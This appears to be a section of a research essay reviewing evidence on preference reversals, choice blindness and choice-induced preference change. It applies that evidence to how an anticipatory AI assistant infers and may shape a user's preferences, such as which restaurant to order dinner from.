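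### Steady choices and steady prices

If a preference is a probability, a person can have one ranking and still answer differently from day to day. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) tested whether this variation explains the reversals. In their main experiment, 184 people chose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. They also chose between each bet and sure amounts from £4 to £11, facing every pair four times. Loomes and Pogrebna used these choices to estimate the sure amount that each person would choose over the bet half the time, and treated that amount as the bet's value to the person.

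The same people also stated a value for each bet four times, using a slider. The instructions avoided mentioning buying, selling or prices.

| How the researchers obtained the values | Chose the safer bet, valued the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, valued the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from repeated choices | 12 people | 1 person |
| Stated directly | 117 people | 1 person |

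Reversals nearly disappear when the values come from choices, but persist when people state the values themselves. The average value of the long shot was £6.55 by the choice method and £18.32 by the slider. Eighty-five people typically valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times.

Random variation cannot explain a gap like this, because people were fairly consistent within each method. Those who stated a high value for one long shot tended to state a high value for another (a rank correlation of .92). But their stated values for the long shot correlated only weakly with the values inferred from their choices (.17). Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and valuing involve different mental processes, and they decline to say which expresses the true preference.

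This is hard to explain, at least for gambles, if people have a single stored ranking that they report with some noise. It fits better with the idea that the probability of a choice depends on how people are asked. An assistant that predicted the safer bet for these people would have been right about their choices nearly every time, but wrong about which bet they would value more.

### How accurate a prediction can be

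A person who varies from one occasion to the next sets a limit on anyone who tries to predict them. If the Friday user picks A with probability p, independently each week, then the best guess is whichever restaurant is more likely, and its long-run accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p. The chance that the user makes the same choice on two different Fridays is

p² + (1 − p)²

If a user chooses A over B 70% of the time, always guessing A is right 70% of the time, but the user agrees with their own earlier choice only 58% of the time. A good predictor can therefore beat retest agreement, but researchers can still use retest agreement to estimate the highest possible accuracy. If a user repeated 80% of their choices between two options, and all of those choices were equally uncertain, that maximum would be about 89%, unless the assistant learned what makes the user's choices vary, such as what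 they had for lunch.

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since updated with newer models. The researchers collected two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 US adults, then had Claude Opus 5.5 answer further questions about politics, religion and family as each person would. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

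| Basis for predicting a person's survey answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the group | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

So a model with rich information comes fairly close to a person's own consistency on questions of attitude. The simulations did much worse at predicting choices in five economic games that the participants played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the richest information missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for guessing the group's average. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions but had a correlation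 of .90, so people had steady tendencies that the simulations missed. A failed prediction is therefore weak evidence that the person had no preference.

A model can also score well without learning much about any individual. If 80% of customers prefer A, an assistant that predicts A for everybody will be right 80% of the time without identifying anyone who prefers B. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found signs of this in language models that imitated particular people from their earlier survey answers. The models' accuracy averaged 68 to 72% across 17 decision tasks. But on individual questions, the correlation between the models' answers and the people's answers was mostly below .30, and for about half of the tasks it was no better than a random baseline.

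The models were also more rational than the people. In a task where the best strategy is always to bet on the more likely outcome, every model did so, compared with 30% of the people. Most of the models failed to reproduce several well-known effects of how a question is framed. An assistant built this way would tend to treat users as having firmer preferences than they do.

What users say matters to them is not always a good guide to their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who regularly handle work email to look at pairs of imagined emails and choose which one they would rather have an AI system draft a reply to. Afterward, the participants ranked four features by importance, and urgency came out slightly ahead of the effort of writing the reply. But in their 750 choices, urgency made no overall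 difference, and effort was the only reliable predictor.

A rule that weighted the features by what participants said predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on their behavior. That advantage is small, and Lai and colleagues apparently derived the behavioral weights from the same choices they used to test them. A machine-learning model that they tested on choices it had not seen gives a fairer figure of 60.5%, still significantly better than the stated weights. Nobody made the same comparison twice, so we can't tell how close 61% is to the highest accuracy possible. The result also doesn't show that people lacked a preference about when they want help, since they may have had a steady one and been mistaken about the reasons for it.

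An assistant that tried to avoid these problems by acting only for users who choose consistently might be unable to identify them. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) asked people to divide money with their best friend at varying exchange rates and scored how well each person's choices fitted a single ranking of the options. The choices fitted far better than random ones would, which is evidence for stable preferences in this task. But in a study of 148 people, the reliability of one common score across two rounds of the same task was only .43 to .52, where 1 is perfect. Nitsch and colleagues attribute this mainly to most people being about equally consistent.

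### Which decisions fit the premise

The gambling experiments support premise 2 best for options that are new and about equally good. Slovic also applies the idea that preferences are constructed to important, complex decisions, such as choosing a job, a home or a surgical treatment. Few people make these choices often enough to settle on a ranking through experience.

People can also lack a ranking when two familiar goals conflict. In 1988 Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programs, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. Everyone presumably wants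 to save both lives and money, but these participants seem to have had no fixed rate for trading one for the other.

Premise 2 is weakest for habitual decisions. Someone who has tried both restaurants many times and had to compare them may well have a ranking to retrieve. Even if they work it out again each week, they will probably reach the same result. But habit doesn't prove that someone has a ranking, because a person can keep ordering from A without ever having considered B.

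The Friday user falls in between. They know both restaurants and will probably never be unhappy with either, but 35 orders to 15 suggests that the choice is often close or depends on the day. The assistant can reasonably predict that they will order dinner, and can estimate the probability that they will choose A. If a new restaurant opens with food the user has never tried, at twice the price, the assistant can infer very little from the last fifty Fridays about whether they would order from it.

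## Choice blindness and what acceptance shows

After an assistant orders dinner from restaurant A, usually the only feedback it gets is whether the user cancels the order. Acceptance would be good evidence that the user preferred A if people reliably objected to outcomes they did not want. Psychologists in Sweden tested this by asking people to choose between options, then secretly handing them the one they had turned down. Most people did not report the switch, a failure the psychologists called choice blindness. Researchers still disagree about how often people notice the switch but keep quiet.

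### Swapping the photographs

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment, which had 120 participants. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In some rounds, the participant then had to pick it up and explain the choice.

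For three of the 15 pairs each participant saw, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, with the other face on it. The experimenter slid over the hidden card and covered the original with a sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had rejected. The switch took about two seconds.

Participants reported only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately. In an interview afterward, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped faces. Even counting these later reports, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. Before learning about the trick, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said they would have spotted such a swap.

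Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair of faces. Those with unlimited time caught more swaps, but those with five seconds did no better than those with two. Whether the faces were fairly similar or clearly different made no difference to detection. Even with unlimited time and clearly different faces, participants immediately caught no more than 27% of swaps.

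### Reasons for choices people had not made

Some of the explanations could only have been about the wrong face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others must have been about the original choice. Someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many of the explanations would have fitted either face.

Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations no different from the others in emotion, detail or confidence. People questioned their own motives somewhat more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of explanations. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) later compared the wording of 391 explanations by computer and again found very few differences between explanations of real and swapped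 choices.

The evidence doesn't establish the more radical interpretation that people also invent many of the reasons they give for their real choices. Whether or not the photographs had been swapped, people were describing the one in their hand, so their descriptions could sound alike even if those who had really chosen the face remembered their reasons correctly.

The result still matters to anyone checking whether a user endorses what an assistant did. Someone eating dinner from A can probably say what is good about it even if they never considered B, so a developer who asks "Why did you like this?" may get a fluent and sincere answer that has nothing to do with how A compares with B.

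### Jam, tea and political opinions

In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a tasting stand in a supermarket and asked 180 shoppers to choose between two jams and between two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. For either the jams or the teas, an experimenter secretly turned the jars over. When the shopper went to sample their favorite again and explain why it was better, they got the one they had rejected.

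Shoppers reported no more than half of the swaps even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The researchers had promised half of the shoppers that they could take their chosen product home, expecting this to make them more attentive. The promise made no difference for jam, and for tea those shoppers detected fewer swaps than the others did (20% compared with 46%). A free packet of tea is a small stake, but the result does not support the idea that people object as soon as they have something to lose.

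In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) studied moral opinions rather than tastes. They asked 160 people in a park to rate how much they agreed with 12 statements. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come off, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to support it.

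| What the researchers switched | Swaps reported at once | Swaps reported in all |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | at most 26% |
| Jams | 14% | 33% |
| Teas | 14% | 32% |
| Moral statements | 41% | 47% |

The totals for jam and tea are generous estimates of detection because they include shoppers who only said that the product seemed different the second time. People were more likely to object to a reversed moral statement if they had felt strongly about the original, but they still accepted nearly a third of the reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Fifty-three percent of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

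Accepting an altered opinion doesn't always mean adopting it. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a political survey so that their overall score favored the other side (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% of them accepted the false overall score as their own. Some also became more open to voting for the other side.

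Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same thing before a presidential election in Argentina. In street interviews, 56 people left 60% of the altered answers unchanged, but nobody who supported a candidate switched to the other. In a much larger online version, people left 55% of 4,848 altered answers unchanged. About 5% of them then changed their voting intention, not significantly more than the 3.9% in a control group with unaltered answers.

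McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, found a similar gap when they swapped people's choices of investments and pensions. Among the responses that did not flag the swap, 62% still reflected the person's original preference and only 20% implied a significant change. Inferring these people's preferences from what they accepted would usually have given the wrong answer.

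### Noticing without saying so

All these figures count what people reported. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that people often notice a swap and keep quiet. They showed 41 people pairs of photographs and asked which photograph in each pair had the higher beauty rating. In eight of 30 rounds, the computer then displayed the photograph the person had not picked and asked why they had picked it. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterward, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to find the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

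Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and mistook about 3% of the other pairs for swaps. On average, their pupils widened both after swaps they reported and after swaps they did not. Ten people never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted to making up reasons for choosing them. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

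The evidence is weaker for faces, which most of the earlier experiments used. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the test with black-and-white portraits, the 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. But they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had openly objected to, so the memory test must have missed many swaps that they had noticed at the time.

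A rough correction is possible. Participants later picked out 52.7% of the swaps they had reported and wrongly picked 8.7% of the pairs without a swap. Suppose they would pick out silently noticed swaps at the first rate and unnoticed ones at the second. If q is the share of unreported swaps that they noticed, then

0.294 = 0.527q + 0.087(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.47. On these assumptions, people noticed about half of the swaps they let pass. The estimate rests on only 68 unreported swaps, but it suggests that silence was often a decision and often an oversight.

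The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues also found in 2023 that pupils widen after unreported swaps, but they attributed this to mental effort and concluded that people were unaware of the swap. People's eyes might react to something unexpected without their knowing what it was. The memory test is better evidence because participants had to say which pairs the computer had swapped.

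Other findings suggest that many people do miss the swap. In a memory experiment that Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom published in 2008, participants often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. People who had noticed the swap and kept quiet should not have made that mistake. Sleight of hand is also harder to suspect than a computer error, and Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments that used sleight of hand.

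Asking people afterward doesn't settle whether they noticed a swap. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, found that adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at once but between 55% and 58% afterward. Many may have noticed and kept quiet, but people may also claim to have noticed once an interviewer hints at a trick. In Grassi and colleagues' portrait experiment, everyone who answered the question after the explanation said they had noticed, though only about half had mentioned it beforehand.

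### Trust and politeness

People may keep quiet because they trust the experimenter more than their own memory. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025). They had 77 students choose between faces on a computer, with a button marked "I chose the other card" that let them object. For two groups, a fake error message interrupted the experiment, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. He acted confidently with one group and told the other that he lacked the skills for this sort of problem.

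At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher objected, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of a control group that saw no error. The researchers infer that people assume by default that an experimenter makes no mistakes. By the final swap, the groups no longer differed significantly.

In two further experiments, a stranger's remarks in the waiting room or a less professional welcome message also made people more likely to report the first swap. But those participants objected slightly more often even when nothing had been swapped. They had apparently become more willing to object, but not necessarily better at noticing swaps.

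Politeness is another possible reason for silence. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) compared 18 autistic adults with 32 others, because earlier research suggested that autistic people are less susceptible to social pressure. If people kept quiet to please the experimenter, the autistic group should have objected more often, but both groups objected equally rarely.

This is only weak evidence against social pressure. The groups were small, and both reported so few swaps that a difference would have been hard to detect. Participants also objected by ticking a box on a laptop, which is less awkward than contradicting a person. If politeness matters mainly in face-to-face experiments, this study was poorly suited to detecting its effect.

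### Why a person might not object

Grassi and colleagues suggest that people object only when getting the wrong outcome costs them more than speaking up. Marchant and colleagues add that it depends on how likely people think a mistake is. A simple rule combines the two ideas. A person objects if

p × d > c

where p is how likely they think it is that they got the wrong outcome, d is how much worse that outcome is for them, and c is the cost of objecting.

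Someone who doesn't notice a swap has p close to zero, so they stay silent even if they would have hated the outcome. Someone who notices but doesn't want to accuse the experimenter has high p and high c. Someone who doesn't care has d close to zero, and has no reason to object even if they are certain about the swap and objecting is easy. One participant in the photograph experiment called the choice "a 50:50 decision" and later correctly identified that pair as swapped.

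These cases imply different things about what the person wants. Indifference between A and B fits premise 2, the claim that people often have no ranking until they deliberate, but a person can also deliberate and decide that the two are equally good. Someone who stays silent out of politeness may firmly prefer the other option. A person who misses a swap may have had a clear preference when they chose and then remembered it poorly. Choice blindness is therefore not direct evidence for premise 2, though researchers often cite it to show that preferences are unstable.

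The rule also applies when a user knows what an assistant has done. Suppose the assistant has ordered dinner from A, and dinner from B would be worth $3 more to the user. If they would pay $5 to avoid the extra wait and hunger of canceling and reordering, they will eat A's food. Their acceptance shows only that they don't prefer B by more than $5.

### How much acceptance is worth

The experiment with the actor makes it possible to estimate how much an acceptance reveals. Across the three groups, students objected to about 20% of swapped faces and about 2.4% of faces they had really chosen. Suppose an observer sees a student accept a face and, before that, thought it equally likely that the face was the chosen one or the rejected one. The probability that the student had chosen it is now

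0.976 / (0.976 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55

A student's acceptance of a face raises the probability that it was the one they chose from 50% to only 55%. An objection raises the probability that it was the wrong face from 50% to 89%, because students rarely objected to faces they had chosen.

The figure depends on how often people object to the wrong outcome. People objected to 56% of the swaps with color photographs, so acceptance there would raise the probability to about 69%, assuming nobody objects to a photograph they did choose.

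Objections can also mislead about what people want. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people sometimes very confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they seemed to have reached it through the wrong action. Similarly, a user might cancel an order from their favorite restaurant because they don't remember asking for it.

A long run of acceptances is weaker evidence than it looks, because a user's silences usually have the same cause. If the silences were independent and the user always preferred the same restaurant, ten acceptances at the rates in the actor experiment would raise the probability that the assistant is ordering from the preferred one from 50% to 88%. But someone who never reads the assistant's notices will accept all ten orders whatever they prefer, so the last nine acceptances add no evidence to the first.

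Trust makes the problem worse. At the swap just after the fake error, acceptance by a student who had met the competent researcher would have raised the probability to about 53%, compared with 64% for a student who had met the incompetent one. If users treat assistants in a similar way, they will complain less about the remaining mistakes of an assistant with a good record. Its developers could easily take the lack of complaints as a sign that it had stopped making mistakes.

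### Where the comparison with assistants breaks down

An assistant that orders from B when the user would have chosen A resembles the experimenter who slides over the wrong photograph. The resemblance is closest when the assistant changes something the user has already chosen, for example by replacing an item in a grocery basket without pointing it out. Most anticipatory actions differ from the photograph swap in two ways, one of which makes the user's acceptance stronger evidence of what they prefer and the other weaker.

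The experimenters hid the switch, so participants had good reason to think that the photograph was their own choice. A user who gets the notice "I ordered dinner from B" knows that the assistant made the decision. They can object without doubting their own memory or embarrassing anyone. Users should therefore object more readily than participants did, provided they read the notice and can still cancel. This difference may fade with time, because a user who looks through last month's orders may not remember which ones the assistant placed. It may also be smaller when a user approves a draft with one tap, because they took part in the decision even if they never thought about the alternatives.

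Participants in the experiments had also looked at both faces and picked one a few seconds earlier, so they could compare the outcome with their choice. A user who hasn't thought about dinner has no such choice to remember. To realize that they would have preferred A, they have to think of A and weigh it against the food that is already on its way. In this respect, the participants had a better chance of objecting than users of an anticipatory assistant do.

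Familiarity may help users notice swaps more than it helped most participants. According to Grassi and colleagues, children in a 2016 experiment detected about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. Someone allergic to half of B's menu will surely notice an order from B and cancel it. The Friday user, who likes both restaurants, has much less reason to. If they accept dinner from B, they may have preferred B, mildly preferred A but not thought switching worth the trouble, or never compared the two. The assistant's log will look the same in each case.

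## Whether making a choice forms the preference for it

If choosing helps to form preferences, a user whose assistant always orders dinner may never come to prefer one restaurant over another. But if people choose by consulting a ranking they already have, the user loses nothing when the assistant picks the right restaurant. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether people come to like an option more because they chose it, or believe they did, an effect called choice-induced preference change.

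### Rating, choosing and rating again

Jack Brehm introduced the standard experiment, known as the free-choice design, in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, such as household goods, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected item's rating goes down.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why choosing something could make a person like it more. According to cognitive dissonance theory, a close choice makes people uncomfortable because the rejected item has attractions and the chosen one has drawbacks, and they relieve the discomfort by revising their opinion of both. According to self-perception theory, people are often unsure what they like and infer it from their own behavior, much as an observer would. Under either theory, a user who picks restaurant A when A and B seem equally good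 should end up liking A slightly more.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings would spread apart even if choosing did not change preferences. Izuma and Murayama (2013) explain in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that this is because ratings are imprecise. A person who gives two items the same rating may still like one more, and the choice reveals which.

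Suppose three people each rate the same two restaurants 7 out of 10. Those ratings differ from how much they actually like the restaurants, which never changes. When they rate the restaurants a second time, their ratings happen to be accurate.

| | True liking of A and B | Choice | Change in rating of chosen restaurant | Change in rating of rejected restaurant | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
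| Person 1 | 6 and 8 | B | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 7 and 7 | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 8 and 6 | A | +1 | −1 | 2 |

The average spread is 1.33 points, even though nobody's liking changed. The spread comes entirely from sorting the ratings by what people chose. A's rating falls by one point for Person 1 and rises by one point for Person 3, and the average change without the sorting is zero.

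*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes how Chen and Risen confirmed the problem in an experiment with paintings. One group rated the paintings, chose between two of them and rated them again. Another group rated the paintings twice before choosing. The ratings of the two paintings spread apart in the same way in both groups, even though the second group chose too late for the choice to have influenced its ratings.

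Izuma and Murayama simulated thousands of experiments in which preferences never changed, and found more spread after close choices than after easy ones. This happens because an easy choice reveals little that the first ratings had not already shown. Researchers had long found the same difference in real experiments, where it seemed to support dissonance theory, but the simulations show that it can appear without any change in preference.

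Researchers have since designed experiments that avoid the artifact. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such experiments with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which falls between the conventional benchmarks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). They found no evidence that journals' tendency to favor positive results explained the effect.

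Choosing probably changes how much people like things by a modest amount. The average effect does not show which part of choosing is responsible. It could be comparing the options, committing to one, or believing afterward that one chose it. This matters because an assistant can do the comparing and committing while the user still thinks of the result as their own choice.

### Choosing without seeing the options

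Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people choose without comparing the options. Twenty-one people first rated how happy they would be to spend next year's vacation in each of 80 places. The researchers then told them that two place names would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and that they should press left or right to pick the one they preferred, but only strings of symbols appeared. After they pressed, the screen showed two place names, usually a pair they had rated equally, with a star above the one on the side they had picked. Because the symbols gave no information about the places, the choices could not have been guided by existing tastes or revealed them.

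Participants then rated the places they thought they had chosen higher than before. Their ratings of the other places did not change.

The researchers told two more groups, of 19 and 20 people, that a computer would choose where they would vacation next year. Participants pressed a button only to confirm which place it had picked. One group saw the same flashing symbols as the blind choosers, and the other saw just the names of the places. The ratings didn't change in either group.

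These two groups resemble users of an anticipatory assistant more than any other participants in the experiments on choice and preference do. But both groups were small, and nobody went on vacation. Even among the blind choosers, the rise for chosen places was not significantly larger than the change for rejected ones, although a combined analysis of all three groups did support a difference between people's own choices and the computer's. The computer also picked at random, whereas an assistant bases its pick on the user's record, so the user might treat that pick as information about their tastes.

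In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, Nakamura and Kawabata (2013) repeated the blind choice with computer-generated faces. Liking for the chosen faces rose among the 20 people who thought they were picking the face they preferred. It did not rise among other participants, who thought they were picking the face they liked less or the rounder one. Apparently, choosing something increases liking only if people understand the choice as an expression of liking, which fits self-perception theory well.

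In another of their results, liking for the chosen faces still rose after the researchers had told participants that the choices were random. This fits less well with the idea that people like an option more only because they believe they chose it, since being told otherwise should then have removed the effect.

The changes may also last. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012), 19 people saw the vacation places and chose freely between them, while a computer chose for 20 others. When people had chosen between places they rated equally, they rated the chosen places higher both a few minutes later and two and a half to three years later. The computer's choices had no effect at either time.

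Because these people could see the options, some of the rise was the artifact that Chen and Risen described. To measure it, the researchers had people in the computer group make their own choices at the end, then sorted their earlier ratings by those choices. Sorted this way, the ratings from the first day also showed a rise, but a smaller one than among the people who had really chosen. Only nine people from each group took part in the follow-up, so the three-year result is tentative.

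### Swapped faces and later choices

The blind choosers had rated the two places equally, so they had no preference to overturn. Johansson and colleagues used the card trick from the earlier choice blindness experiments to test whether a false belief about a choice can also change a preference that a person has just expressed.

Forty people chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs. For three pairs, the experimenter handed them the face they had rejected. They explained why they had picked it, and they rated both faces. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, this time with no swaps.

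| What happened in the first round | Chose the same face in the second round |
|---|---|
| Received the face they had chosen | 93.3% |
| Received the other face | 56.6% |
| Received the other face and noticed | 82.5% |
| Received the other face and did not notice | 43.8% |

After an unnoticed swap, people usually went on to choose the face they had originally rejected. This result probably exaggerates the effect of the swap, because someone with only a weak preference is less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their mind anyway. The 56.6% figure is more reliable because it includes every swap, noticed or not, and the researchers picked the pairs to swap at random. It is still almost 37 percentage points below the figure for faces that people had really chosen.

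The swap also affected ratings. At the end of the experiment, participants rated each face separately on a 10-point scale. They rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the one they had rejected when they had received their choice, but only 0.2 points higher after a swap.

People had spent longer looking at the swapped face, and familiarity alone can increase liking, so a second experiment tested for this effect. Twenty people went through the swap as before, but without rating any faces. Another 20 were given one of the two faces to look at for ten seconds, with no pretense that they had chosen it. After a swap, people in the first group chose their original face again 61.6% of the time. People in the second group did so 78.3% of the time after looking at the face they had rejected and 88.3% of the time after looking at the face they had chosen.

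A false belief about the choice therefore seems to affect later choices more than extra looking does. The evidence is not strong, because the difference between 61.6% and 78.3% was only just significant, and the test treated choices as independent although each person made several. The open handover also resembles an assistant that orders from B and says so. Consistency was ten percentage points lower after the open handover, which could easily have been chance, but the group was too small to rule out a modest effect.

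Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, pointed out that Johansson and colleagues had always asked for a rating of the supposedly chosen face first, so a tendency to score the first face higher would have produced the same result. Those early scores could then have influenced the later ones. The second experiment partly answers this criticism, because consistency fell there even though nobody rated anything.

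Taya and colleagues ran a version with 32 people in Singapore and collected all the ratings at the end, on average about six minutes after the choices. They measured, in standard deviations, how much more attractive people found the face they had originally picked.

| What people did after choosing | Lead of the original choice, same day | Lead about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.68 | 0.54 |
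| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swap weakened people's original preference but did not reverse it on average. Two weeks later, among the 25 people who rated the faces again, both this effect and the boost from explaining a real choice had disappeared.

### Political opinions a week later

Political opinions can also change in this way, though we might expect them to resist it better than opinions about strangers' faces. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 policy statements on a tablet. One proposed moving control of elementary schools from local authorities back to the state. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The software had moved two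 of them to the opposite side of the scale.

All participants read out the statement and said where they stood, and half also explained their reasons. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. Everyone rated the statements twice more, a few minutes later and about a week later, before the researchers revealed the trick.

People's attitudes shifted toward the altered answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. Strandberg and colleagues replicated these results with 232 people and found that those with better analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

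The contrast with Taya and colleagues' experiment is hard to explain, because their participants also gave reasons and the effect with faces still disappeared. Perhaps an argument for a policy is easier to remember than a reason for liking a face, and people who recall the argument find it convincing again.

Alternatively, people may have misremembered their answers rather than changed their opinions. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when people who had missed a swap were later asked for their original answers, they shifted 68% of the swapped answers in the direction of the swap but misreported only 19% of the unaltered ones. Someone who wants to be consistent might repeat what they think they said last week, which would change their rating without much change in what they believe.

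Altered answers have less reliable effects on how people vote. They swayed some voters in the Swedish election study by Hall and colleagues but made no clear difference in the Argentine one by Rieznik and colleagues. The Argentines who took part online were less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they didn't correct the alterations. Rieznik and colleagues suggest that people detected the changes unconsciously, but the software had also moved those answers close to the middle of the scale, where people might feel less sure of any answer. *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that similar false feedback in the United States can make people see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily".

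### Lotteries and job offers

Economists have reason to doubt all of these experiments because the choices usually had no consequences, the researchers deceived the participants, and a place name or a photograph leaves out much of what a person would want to know. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) designed an experiment without these problems. They used lotteries, paid participants according to one of their choices, and submitted their plan for review before collecting data.

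To control what people chose without tricking them, the experiment made the first choice obvious. One lottery offered a 56% chance of £3.60 and otherwise £1.20. Some participants chose between this lottery and a slightly worse one, for example with a 51% chance of the same £3.60, so they picked the original. Others compared it with a slightly better one, so they rejected the original. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one, which offered a 62% chance of £3.20 and otherwise £1.40. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had picked the original lottery should have been more likely to choose it this time than those who had rejected it.

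People who had first picked the original lottery in this pair were no more likely to choose it later than people who had first rejected it, with 47% of each group choosing it. Each participant faced eight such pairs. On average, people who had first picked the original lotteries chose them again 6.05 times, compared with 6.02 times for those who had first rejected them (p = 0.37). A group that had never seen the original lotteries chose them 6.06 times. Alós-Ferrer and Granic excluded people who had chosen a plainly worse lottery at least once, which left 586 people in the main comparison.

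This is good evidence that merely picking something changes people's preferences little or not at all, at least for lotteries. It is weaker evidence about choices that require a trade-off. Someone who takes a 56% chance of a prize over a 51% chance of the same prize learns nothing about their tastes, because anybody who likes money would do the same. But a user who picks A's spicier food over B's faster delivery could reasonably infer something about their own tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that they did not test such choices.

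Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, studied a hypothetical choice with real trade-offs. They had 28 students rate features of a job, such as a long commute or a private office, before learning which jobs were on offer. The students then chose between a job with higher pay and better vacations and one with a shorter commute and a private office. By the time they decided, their ratings had shifted to favor the job they were choosing. For example, students who took the better-paid job minded its cubicle less than before.

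A week later, the students' ratings of how desirable the features were had returned to about where they started. The students had also rated each feature's importance from 0 to 8. At first they rated the strengths and weaknesses of the job they would later choose as equally important. When they decided, they rated the strengths 1.3 points higher than the weaknesses, but a week later the difference was 0.4 points. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shifts in preference faded within 15 minutes.

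Sharot and colleagues' three-year result need not contradict this, because the two experiments measured different things. Sharot's participants rated the places they had chosen, whereas Simon's rated general features of jobs after learning that both companies had moved out of state. Someone who once chose Greece might still like it slightly more for that reason, without caring more about beaches in general. Similarly, choosing A could make a user like A more without making them care less about fast delivery.

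Simon and colleagues also report from earlier experiments that such shifts happen mostly before people decide. If so, weighing the options helps form a preference. Dissonance theory cannot fully explain that effect, because it describes what happens after a decision. But weighing cannot explain the blind-choice results, because people had nothing to weigh. Preferences can apparently change both while people compare the options and when they later think about what they chose.

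### Whose choice the user thinks it was

After an assistant has ordered from A on ten Fridays, the effect on the user's preference may depend on whether they see the orders as the assistant's choices or their own. If they see them as the assistant's, they may be as undecided between A and B as they were at the start. In that case, the assistant's orders have kept them from forming a preference. If they see the orders as their own, they may come to prefer A because of choices they never made, and the assistant's prediction will have changed their preference or created one.

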